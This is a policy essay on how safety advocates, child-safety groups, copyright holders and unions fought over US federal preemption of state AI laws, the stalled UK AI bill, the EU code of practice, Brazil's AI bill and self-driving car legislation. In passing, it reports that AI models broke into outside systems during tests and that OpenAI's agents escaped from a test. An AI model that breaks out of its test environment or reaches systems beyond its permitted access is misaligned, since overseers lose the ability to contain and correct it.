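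The order required the draft bill to leave several kinds of state law alone, including laws on child safety and data center infrastructure, which address two of the most popular complaints about AI. It said a national framework should ensure that copyrights are respected, but it didn't exempt state laws on copyright or frontier safety. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the frontier laws in California and New York rely heavily on disclosure.

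Even the exemption for child safety had limits. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the administration opposed a Utah bill that would have made AI developers publish plans for both public safety and child protection. In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump to object to this kind of interference. Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

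### Two packages in March 2026

The White House's March 20 recommendations to Congress included protections for children, help with energy costs, and limits on AI copies of people's voices and faces. In return, Congress would stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. States could still decide where companies may build data centers and enforce general laws to protect children and consumers.

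Safety advocates would have lost the most from this plan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that frontier risks were not a major focus of the recommendations. The only related request was that the appropriate agencies understand and plan for national security concerns. CSET thought the administration would prefer to ban states from regulating AI development and leave it unregulated at the federal level too.

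Blackburn's own draft, published two days earlier, offered something to more groups. It was meant to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a slogan from the conservative activist Mike Davis. The draft included KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, the second of which would give people a federal property right over their voice and likeness. It required audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias, and it would override state laws only where they conflicted with its own protections. It also created a federal program to test advanced AI for severe risks, which Lennett interpreted as an attempt to reassure people who feared losing state safety laws.

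The size of this package was also a weakness. Blackburn wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and to place a duty of care on AI developers. CSET expected the industry to oppose both intensely. Like the three-measure package in the vote-trading example, the draft contained enough new demands to put off people who might have accepted fewer.

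### An offer to safety advocates

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that benefited safety advocates most. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The audit requirement went beyond California's law. Roll Call reported a maximum penalty of $1 million a day.

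Other members of the coalition would have lost protections in exchange. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the overridden laws included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which copyright holders can use to find out who has copied their work. The draft would also have overridden part of a second California law, on watermarks in AI-generated content, which matters to people worried about misinformation.

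The safety groups could therefore have gained at their partners' expense, but the leading ones refused. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any such plan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

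Their refusal may have been a mistake if they cared only about frontier safety, since the draft offered audits nationwide and its preemption would have expired after three years. Much depends on what the states would have done in that time. California's two auditing laws of September 2026, which do not require audits, suggest that some states were willing to go further. ARI may also have doubted that Congress would keep the safety duties intact in the final text.

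The draft had little other support. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from groups representing industry, labor and civil society. In July, Trahan's FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to rules on catastrophic risk. It did not preempt laws on training data and watermarks, so copyright holders and critics of misinformation had less reason to object.

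### The offer to trade preemption for child safety

Four days after the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a different trade with Blackburn. She would get KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age checks for online services, and the administration would get preemption of some state AI laws. She had named KOSA as a condition a year earlier, so the White House was offering much of what she had asked for.

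It was unclear how much the states would lose. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the package would block state AI regulation for three years. Blackburn's office denied that this was a blanket preemption and said it depended on subject matter. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, this meant the federal package would override state AI laws only in the areas it covered.

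The difference mattered to safety advocates because the reported package contained no frontier safety rules. If it overrode only state laws on the subjects it covered, California's frontier law would survive. If it blocked state AI regulation generally, that law could disappear with nothing to replace it, while the children's groups and performers gained new federal protections.

Combining the bills also attracted new opponents. Privacy advocates worried that age checks would require companies to collect sensitive data, and free speech groups objected too. Even some supporters of preemption disliked the combination. ITIF, a think tank that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) that combining the bills could sabotage the debate on each subject.

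The White House could satisfy some child-safety campaigners and still face opposition from others, because they disagreed about what the law should require of social media companies. The Senate's version of KOSA would give companies a duty of care to prevent harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression among young users. House leaders instead wanted companies to maintain "reasonable" policies against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and threats of violence. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), 15 children's and medical groups endorsed the House package in late June, while Blackburn and leading Senate Democrats insisted on the duty of care.

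### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

By September, the debate had moved back to catastrophic risk. AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and that companies could go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model. The negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The bill would again give safety advocates something that many of their partners had not asked for, while also overriding state AI laws.

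The talks stalled before the election. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate usually requires unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop it.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord was also a concession to safety advocates, but it required no vote in Congress and companies could later abandon it. It gave legislators a reason to wait.

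In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that supports regulation can evidently offer safety advocates its own deal, which they may find harder to refuse than one from a company that opposes all rules.

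### Whether breadth made the coalition hard to buy off

The offers would have benefited different members of the coalition.

| Offer | Members who would have gained | Frontier safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, May 2025 | None | Not covered |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Child-safety groups and performers, on paper | Not covered |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No clear concession | Not covered |
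| Executive order, December 2025 | Child-safety groups and data center opponents | Not covered |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Child-safety groups, performers and data center opponents | Planning by federal agencies |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Child-safety groups, performers and conservatives | Federal testing program |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Safety advocates | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
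| White House trade, June 2026 | Child-safety groups and performers | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety advocates | Incident reports, audits and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Safety advocates | Duty of care and power to block models |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Safety advocates, to a limited extent | Court orders to block models |

Most of the offers were aimed either at children's groups and performers or at safety advocates. The main exception was Blackburn's March draft, which had so many other provisions that the industry was unlikely to accept it. Unions had little to gain from any of the offers, although Trahan said her draft with Obernolte would protect workers.

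The early offers may have failed because splitting a coalition this broad takes too many concessions. The events of June 2025 give this explanation some support. Cruz made concessions on two subjects, but many other groups kept fighting. A senator who had worried only about musicians could now also hear from unions, consumer groups and Republican governors.

However, Blackburn said the people the exceptions were supposed to protect had found them unacceptable. She did not say that unions or governors changed her mind. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the concession was badly drafted. Cruz and Blackburn announced it on a Sunday night and the Senate voted about a day later, so they had almost no time to fix the wording. A clear exemption for child-safety and voice laws might well have kept Blackburn's support and saved the ban.

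The coalition's breadth may still have helped indirectly, by exposing the flaw in the offer. Arnold and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, published their analysis within hours, and ARI made the same point about the ELVIS Act. A songwriters' association or a parents' group might not have noticed so quickly that a condition at the end of a long list could cancel its exemption. Other members also had a strong reason to tell these groups that the offer was worthless, since they would have been left behind if it succeeded. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the groups learned of the problem from their partners.

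The June 2026 trade is stronger evidence against the idea that breadth protects a coalition. Blackburn helped defeat preemption in 2025, but a year later she was leading the negotiations for it, even though the rest of the coalition had not narrowed. She was willing to support preemption in exchange for concessions, the White House was willing to discuss them, and the main difficulties were disagreements over KOSA and the reach of the preemption.

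### A coalition that can block a law but not write one

A second explanation is that the coalition can block legislation but cannot get it passed. It helped defeat preemption in July and December 2025, but it had won no federal frontier safety law by early December 2026. The safety groups' rejection of the Obernolte-Trahan draft also fits this explanation, because they put the coalition's shared opposition to preemption ahead of a bill that met some of their own demands.

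The veto still helped safety because it kept stronger state laws possible. In July 2025, California had not yet passed SB 53, New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois had no frontier law. A ten-year ban would probably have prevented or discouraged all three. Safety advocates had too few supporters to defeat the ban alone, so by the two-part standard this is a fairly clear case of a broad coalition helping. The coalition never had to agree on the text of the state laws that followed.

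In state politics, too, concessions don't always split a coalition. In September 2026, California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centers, and others on auditors and automated management, according to Lau and colleagues. Each group could get its own law without giving up anyone else's. The same was true of the performers who supported SB 1047 after winning protections for themselves. The federal offers were more divisive because they were conditional on preemption, so a gain for one member could hurt another.

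Blaming the coalition for the lack of a federal law is also misleading. Republican senators blocked the safety bills in September, and the House and Senate disagreed about child safety for reasons that had little to do with frontier AI. Even with their money and the president's support, the AI companies could not get a law through Congress either. Many groups in this dispute can block legislation, and nobody has shown that a narrower safety coalition would have passed a bill. The coalition's members have also put much more effort into fighting preemption together than into campaigning for a joint federal bill, so their ability to write one has hardly been tested.

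### After the midterms

Because Democrats won in November, supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes to pass it from January 2027, so another ban without concessions has little chance. But Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expected the threat of a veto to favor light regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

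Preemption is an obvious concession for Democrats to offer, because Trump wants it and only Congress can give it to him. For the coalition, the question is who would benefit from what Democrats get in return. Child-safety groups may be harder to win over with such a deal than they were in June, because they might be able to get their own law without helping to preempt anyone else's. The Senate's version of KOSA had 76 co-sponsors, more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto if all 100 senators vote. The main obstacle was the House, which will have new leaders. However, some co-sponsors are leaving the Senate, and not all of the others would vote against the president.

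Safety advocates have no comparable majority for a testing rule, so they are more likely to need a trade. They could lower the risk of a deal that leaves them out by getting their partners to promise, before any offer arrives, to oppose preemption of state frontier laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Child-safety groups would give up little by promising this if preemption covered only the subjects in the federal bill, as Blackburn's office said it would. Safety advocates would have to make a similar promise about laws on training data and watermarks, which the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have given up for their benefit.

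## Copyright holders as allies

Training-data laws matter most to authors, performers, publishers and record companies, who can't charge for copying they can't detect. As allies, they bring money, famous supporters and the ability to sue. But an AI company can satisfy many of them by paying for their work, without making its models any safer.

### What they want

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government consulted on a plan to let developers train AI on any copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. According to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it received 11,520 responses, mostly from the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the plan. Creators wanted developers to ask permission, pay, and disclose what they had used. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asked for disclosure detailed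 enough for creators to find their own work, because they can't otherwise enforce their rights or negotiate a license.

Performers also want control over copies of their voices and faces, which copyright law does not fully protect. The British government is considering a right similar to the one in the NO FAKES Act.

Copyright holders disagree about how to divide licensing money. Publishers and record companies can license thousands of works at once, while individual creators worry about getting a small share. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors half of the $5,000 that Microsoft would pay to train on a book for three years. Many British creative groups did not want the government to regulate such deals because they thought they could bargain for themselves if the law made developers disclose their training data.

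### Fame and lawsuits

Copyright holders can get politicians' attention without a mass movement. Phelan's petition had just over 10,000 of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate. But in 2025 the House of Lords, with support from stars such as Elton John, repeatedly voted to add disclosure duties to a data bill, which delayed the bill for weeks.

Copyright holders can sue more easily than safety groups. Courts usually require a claimant to show a specific injury, which is hard for a group worried about what a model might do in the future. An author only has to show that a company copied her book. In the United States, if she registered the copyright in time, she can claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving how much money she lost. The top of that range is for deliberate infringement. Her lawyers can also demand internal documents about how the company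 collected its data.

Three authors used these advantages against Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, so the company did not need permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a library, and he said it would have to stand trial for that. He then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright holders. The eventual settlement covered about 480,000 books, so the damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book, or $1.5 billion in total, which was 1,500 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

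### Disclosure, records and cost

A developer that has to tell a novelist whether it used her book needs a record of where its data came from and which models were trained on that data. Safety evaluators could use the same record to check whether a model was trained on detailed virology, or on the questions in a safety test, which would make its score on that test unreliable. If one model turned out to be dangerous, investigators could look for others trained on the same material.

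A record of training data would have to suit both copyright holders and safety evaluators. The European Union's template for public summaries of training data requires large developers to list the websites they took the most material from. A newspaper can look for its own site on the list, but an evaluator would learn little about what biological material the data contains. Copyright holders also want the information published, while evaluators might prefer to see some of it in confidence, since a public guide to the data behind a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce that ability.

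Some safety advocates also hope that copyright claims will slow AI development, which was one reason Harrison recommended an alliance with artists in 2023. The delay may be short, though. If license fees took a tenth of a training budget that doubled every year, the delay would be about eight weeks, as in the data center example. Anthropic's settlement equaled about 12% of the $13 billion it raised from investors that month, but it was a single payment.

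Alsup's ruling also left companies a cheaper option. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and he found this lawful. Under his ruling, a company can train on a secondhand copy without the author's consent. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote the same week that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI models could flood the market with competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved this harm to the market. If higher courts adopt his view, copyright could become a much bigger obstacle to training.

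A strict national law might only move the training abroad. The British government observed in its report that companies often train models where copyright law is most flexible. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training on its pictures but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

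### Licenses and settlements as a way out

A model trained entirely on licensed material can be as dangerous as one trained on pirated books. Much of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is in scientific papers and textbooks, which a developer can license or, in many cases, use for free.

The Anthropic settlement shows how little a copyright victory may do for safety. The company had to destroy its pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. It did not promise to disclose its future training data or to test its models for dangerous abilities. The settlement also ended the case before a trial that might have made more of the company's practices public.

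The authors had not sued over safety, and they still had reasons to campaign after the settlement, which covered only past copying and did not license future training. A license is more likely than a settlement to change an ally's interests, because a publisher that receives money from an AI company every year would probably lose income if training stopped.

Copyright holders can make these deals with one AI company at a time. In May 2025 The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon, reportedly for at least $20 million a year, while it continued to sue OpenAI and Microsoft. In November Warner Music settled with the AI music company Suno and gave it a license, but Universal and Sony kept suing. A partner that signs a license may keep criticizing the rest of the industry. It may even want stricter disclosure rules, since its license is worth more if other developers can't secretly copy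 the same work. Safety advocates can probably rely on such a partner longer in a campaign for disclosure than in one for a halt.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and won the election. Ministers planned a narrow bill that did not cover copyright. It would have made companies give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, as Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported.

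The bill was already late by early 2025. One source told The Guardian that a draft had been ready before Christmas, although another said there were still no firm proposals. Ministers feared that the bill would draw a backlash from the new Trump administration and make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) gave a similar explanation that March.

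Copyright became involved through the data bill. In May 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the Commons to reject the Lords' disclosure amendment for the third time. He said it was "not comprehensive enough" and promised broader legislation on AI and copyright, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). He had hoped an opt-out would bring the two sides together, but admitted it would not. The Lords eventually gave way. In return, as Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* explains, the government had to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright within nine months.

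By that autumn, ministers were planning a single bill on AI regulation and copyright, which would come no earlier than the next King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025) expected the speech in May 2026. The wider bill tied frontier safety to an older dispute over copyright, which Berry and Huang, of the law firm Linklaters, trace back to 2020. Since then, the government had abandoned a plan after protests from the creative industries and had failed to negotiate a voluntary code.

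In its March 2026 copyright report, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out, found no consensus on a replacement, and said it would not change the law until it was confident the reforms would work. The King's Speech in May contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reported.

Ministers then gave other reasons for not legislating. In June a Conservative peer asked why the government had dropped its commitment to a law covering AI across sectors. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators understood their own sectors best and should regulate AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and she did not blame copyright.

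In the autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used copyright as an argument against a frontier bill. He said existing copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can train on licensed material, and those that copy without permission usually risk a lawsuit, not a criminal charge. The law also doesn't stop companies from training models abroad and selling them in Britain.

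By late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human control. But he wanted an international agreement, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentioned only one piece of legislation, a cyber security bill. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed and argued that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

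Copyright was one of several causes of the delay, and probably not the main one. The narrow bill was already late when ministers added copyright to it, and they did not return to the narrow version after postponing copyright reform. Fear of American retaliation and of losing access to American models explains both the first delay and the latest refusal. At most, copyright explains why ministers made little progress between mid-2025 and the following spring, and even then they may have welcomed a reason to wait.

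Copyright holders lost time too. Kyle had cited the promise of a comprehensive law as a reason to reject an amendment that was ready to pass, and neither the law nor the amendment had been enacted by December 2026. A government can delay several groups' demands at once by promising a single large bill.

One part of the safety agenda may still pass separately. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed adding a clause to the cyber security bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would let officials examine a model but wouldn't necessarily require companies to submit every new model before release.

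### Separate chapters in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both copyright and safety. Companies that provide general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice that companies could sign to show how they would comply. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the copyright chapter promises to avoid known piracy sites, provide a contact for complaints, and respect website owners' instructions not to copy their pages. The safety chapter commits companies to written risk assessments, model evaluations and reports of serious incidents.

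OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. If companies had been required to accept or reject the code as a whole, xAI might well have refused it, as Meta did. Letting companies sign chapters separately therefore probably secured a safety commitment, but only from xAI, and signing does not guarantee that it will comply.

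Copyright holders lost some leverage because xAI could accept the safety commitments without accepting the copyright ones. They still had the law's protection, since a company that doesn't sign a chapter must still obey the Act and show regulators that it complies in some other way. European groups representing authors, performers, publishers and record companies also complained that month that the code and the disclosure template protected them too weakly.

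### One bill in Brazil

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, sets rules for copyright as well as for high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under the version the Senate passed in December 2024, developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, owners could refuse permission, and companies would have to pay for commercial use. Well-known Brazilian musicians and actors campaigned for these articles, and their campaign may have helped the whole bill pass the Senate.

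The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If the deputies change the bill, it has to go back to the Senate. The bill was still unfinished in August, when an advisory council to Congress debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other creators (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*). Copyright was still in dispute, but Motta did not name it as the reason for the delay.

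Meanwhile, a Chamber committee in Brazil approved a narrower bill in June on AI and consumer rights, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Clearing one committee is much easier than passing the whole Congress, so this is weak evidence that the general bill would have moved faster without copyright.

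### Choosing between a package and separate parts

Safety advocates have to weigh the pressure that copyright holders add against the time it takes to settle copyright. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of agreeing on a safety text within a year and a 30% chance of agreeing on a copyright text. If the two are independent, it has an 18% chance of finishing both. The alliance could still help if campaigning by copyright holders made the government much more likely to introduce a finished bill.

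| Design | Chance the text is ready | Chance the government introduces it if ready | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety bill alone | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Single package | 18% | 80% | 14% |
| Separable parts, with copyright holders campaigning less hard | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Separable parts, with copyright holders gone | 60% | 20% | 12% |

With these invented numbers, the package does slightly better than a safety bill alone, even though it is ready much less often. Separable parts do best if copyright holders keep up some of their campaign once the safety part can pass without the copyright part. If they leave, separating the parts works no better than campaigning without them from the start. Copyright holders with large licensing deals are probably the most likely to leave.

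The EU's method reduces this problem. It put both duties into one law, so supporters of each had a reason to want it passed, and left the details to separate chapters that companies could accept or refuse. Companies that refused a chapter still had to meet the duty. Britain's data law gave copyright holders much less. It set a deadline for a report but not for any duty on developers. The government produced the report on time, and it proposed gathering more evidence.

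## Unions as allies

The AFL-CIO union federation also wants AI companies to get permission and pay before they train on copyrighted work, because many performers' pensions depend on licensing income. But most union members own no copyrights, and license fees wouldn't address their worries that employers will replace them or put software in charge of them.

"Labor" covers at least four aims, and each calls for a different law.

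| Aim | A typical demand | Possible benefit to frontier safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job protection | A human driver in every automated truck | Slower use of AI, but not slower development |
| Bargaining over new tools | Talks with the union before an employer installs AI | A way for workers to raise problems |
| Limits on automated management | Human review before software fires anyone | A precedent for human control |
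| Workplace safety | Injury reports and inspections | A model for AI incident reports |

Limits on automated management have come slowly, even in California. A 2021 state law required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and banned quotas that kept them from taking breaks. Lorena Gonzalez, who wrote the law, now leads the state's union federation, which later sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act. That bill would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it covered even harmless tools. Two weeks earlier, he had signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, which the federation supported. The unions had helped safety advocates get a law, but Newsom did not sign legislation on automated management until September 2026.

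### What unions bring

Fortune (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO consists of 65 unions with 15 million workers. These workers vote in almost every congressional district, and their unions remain organized after a bill passes. The unions have branches where AI safety groups have hardly any members. According to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, the heads of union federations in Iowa, Georgia, Nevada and North Carolina joined Gonzalez and the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, in Sacramento to ask for state AI rules.

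Unions can also strike. In February 1969, about 40,000 West Virginia coal miners stopped work until the state agreed to compensate miners with black lung disease. That December, Congress passed a mine safety law that combined dust limits, regular inspections and fines with payments to sick miners. An explosion that killed 78 miners in November 1968 had already put pressure on Congress. But the miners were fighting a hazard that was killing them in particular. An AI catastrophe would threaten union members no more than anybody else, so a union has less reason to strike over it than over layoffs.

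Most unions could strike only against companies that use AI, because few employees of frontier developers belong to a union. Construction unions are the exception, because developers depend on union electricians and plumbers to build their data centers. But these workers also gain the most from the building boom.

### Where their aims meet frontier safety

Unions and safety advocates both ask for human control of AI, but they often mean different things. A nurses' union wants nurses to be able to overrule software at the bedside, while safety advocates want developers to be able to shut down a model that has escaped, which a few engineers could do. Congress could easily require one of these without the other.

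The interests of unions and safety advocates align more closely on whistleblower protection. Unions have good reason to want it to cover more workers than SB 53 does, and wider coverage would also help safety advocates, because a technician or contractor might be the first to notice a problem.

Unions also have experience with incident reporting. Since the 1990s, many American airlines have run programs with their pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration in which pilots report their own mistakes, usually without punishment. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the agency reviews the reports. An AI company could copy this, although someone would have to represent its engineers.

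A union can delay the use of AI in a hospital or a port, which costs the developer some revenue. This delay helps safety less than it seems to, because the developer can still train new models and use them in its own offices, where nobody bargains over their use.

### The AFL-CIO's program

Delegates to the AFL-CIO's convention adopted an AI program in June 2026. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) lists its eight principles: stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, worker training, a say for workers in research and development, transparency and accountability, good practice in government purchasing, and civil rights. The federation promised to campaign for rules to protect working families in every state, a stronger safety net, and a share for workers in the gains from technology.

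The resolution warns of danger to "our safety, our privacy and the very fabric of our democracy" and condemns the release of untested technology. Its examples are lost jobs, surveillance, discrimination and prices set with people's personal data. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or frontier models, and does not call for tests of dangerous abilities. A testing rule would fit under transparency and accountability, but safety advocates would have to persuade the federation to add it.

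Some parts of the labor movement have gone further. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Pro-Human declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. She spoke a few months after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so incidents may do more than arguments to interest unions in frontier risk.

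Unions and safety groups have mostly worked together against federal preemption. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO, the AFT and several other unions signed a letter with ARI, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute asking Congress for federal protections that states could exceed (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The letter is almost entirely about workers and does not request frontier testing. The safety groups were supporting labor's agenda in return for allies in defending state laws.

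The Obernolte-Trahan draft tested this alliance in June by offering frontier audits in exchange for preemption of state laws. Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, replied "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and did not mention the audits. A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), called transparency from the largest developers worthwhile but argued that Congress could require it without banning state laws. The leading safety groups also opposed the draft. If they had accepted it, they would have had to campaign against their union allies.

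### Self-driving vehicles as a test

Self-driving vehicles are the closest test of a joint labor and safety campaign because they can both injure pedestrians and replace drivers.

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, AV START, that autumn. Federal standards were written for cars with a driver, a steering wheel and pedals. A manufacturer could get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The House bill would have raised this limit to 100,000 in stages, and the Senate bill to 80,000. Companies would have had to send the government safety reports, but officials could not have made them wait for approval. States would have lost the power to regulate the design or performance of automated vehicles.

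| Group | Main objection | What the sponsors offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety groups | Too many exempt vehicles and no required test of driving ability | A lower limit on exemptions in the Senate bill |
| Trial lawyers | Companies could force injured customers into private arbitration | Limits on arbitration |
| Teamsters (the truck drivers' union) | Driverless trucks would threaten jobs and other road users | No large trucks in either bill |

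Steptoe noted that both bills excluded large commercial vehicles. Gallagher, in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, thought the exclusion was probably meant to avoid friction with labor. The exclusion gave the Teamsters most of what they wanted, which left others to continue the fight.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Reason reported that the crash made senators warier, and that five Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, kept the bill off the Senate floor. The crash also complicated the case for human drivers as a safeguard, because the one in the Uber had been watching a video on her phone.

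That December the sponsors, John Thune and Gary Peters, released a new draft to satisfy the trial lawyers. The lawyers first said they could support its language on arbitration and state lawsuits. After reading the whole bill, they decided that several new sections would harm consumers, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to a spending law, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018), but Congress was stuck in a dispute over a border wall, and time ran out.

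The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* accused the lawyers of holding up the bill over arbitration, an issue it considered at most tangential to self-driving cars. Arbitration mattered to people injured in a crash, but it had little to do with preventing one. It was probably not the only obstacle. Dodge (2018), in *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*, attributed the failure to Democrats' objections on privacy, safety and preemption. Satisfying the Teamsters had removed one source of opposition, but too many others remained.

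### Human drivers in California

The Teamsters then tried to get their own rule in California. A 2023 bill would have required a trained person in any automated vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The state would have studied the effects on both safety and trucking jobs before the legislature considered removing the requirement. Newsom vetoed it, saying the motor vehicles department already had enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

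Critics could say the union was using safety to protect jobs, much as the royal commissioners accused the Ten Hours campaigners of using children to shorten adults' hours. The planned study of employment supports this suspicion. But the rule could be useful even if the union's motives were mixed, since a driver could help after a breakdown or put out warning signs. Safety advocates would find it harder to decide when the rule should end. If automated trucks became safer than human drivers, there would no longer be a safety case for the rule, but the union would still have a reason to support it.

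The vetoes left the decision to state agencies. In August 2026 the Teamsters sued several of these agencies over California's rules for self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

### Congress in 2026

In February 2026, a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. The bill would override state laws and allow cars without steering wheels, and an industry group was promoting it despite union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Unlike the earlier bills, it covers trucks.

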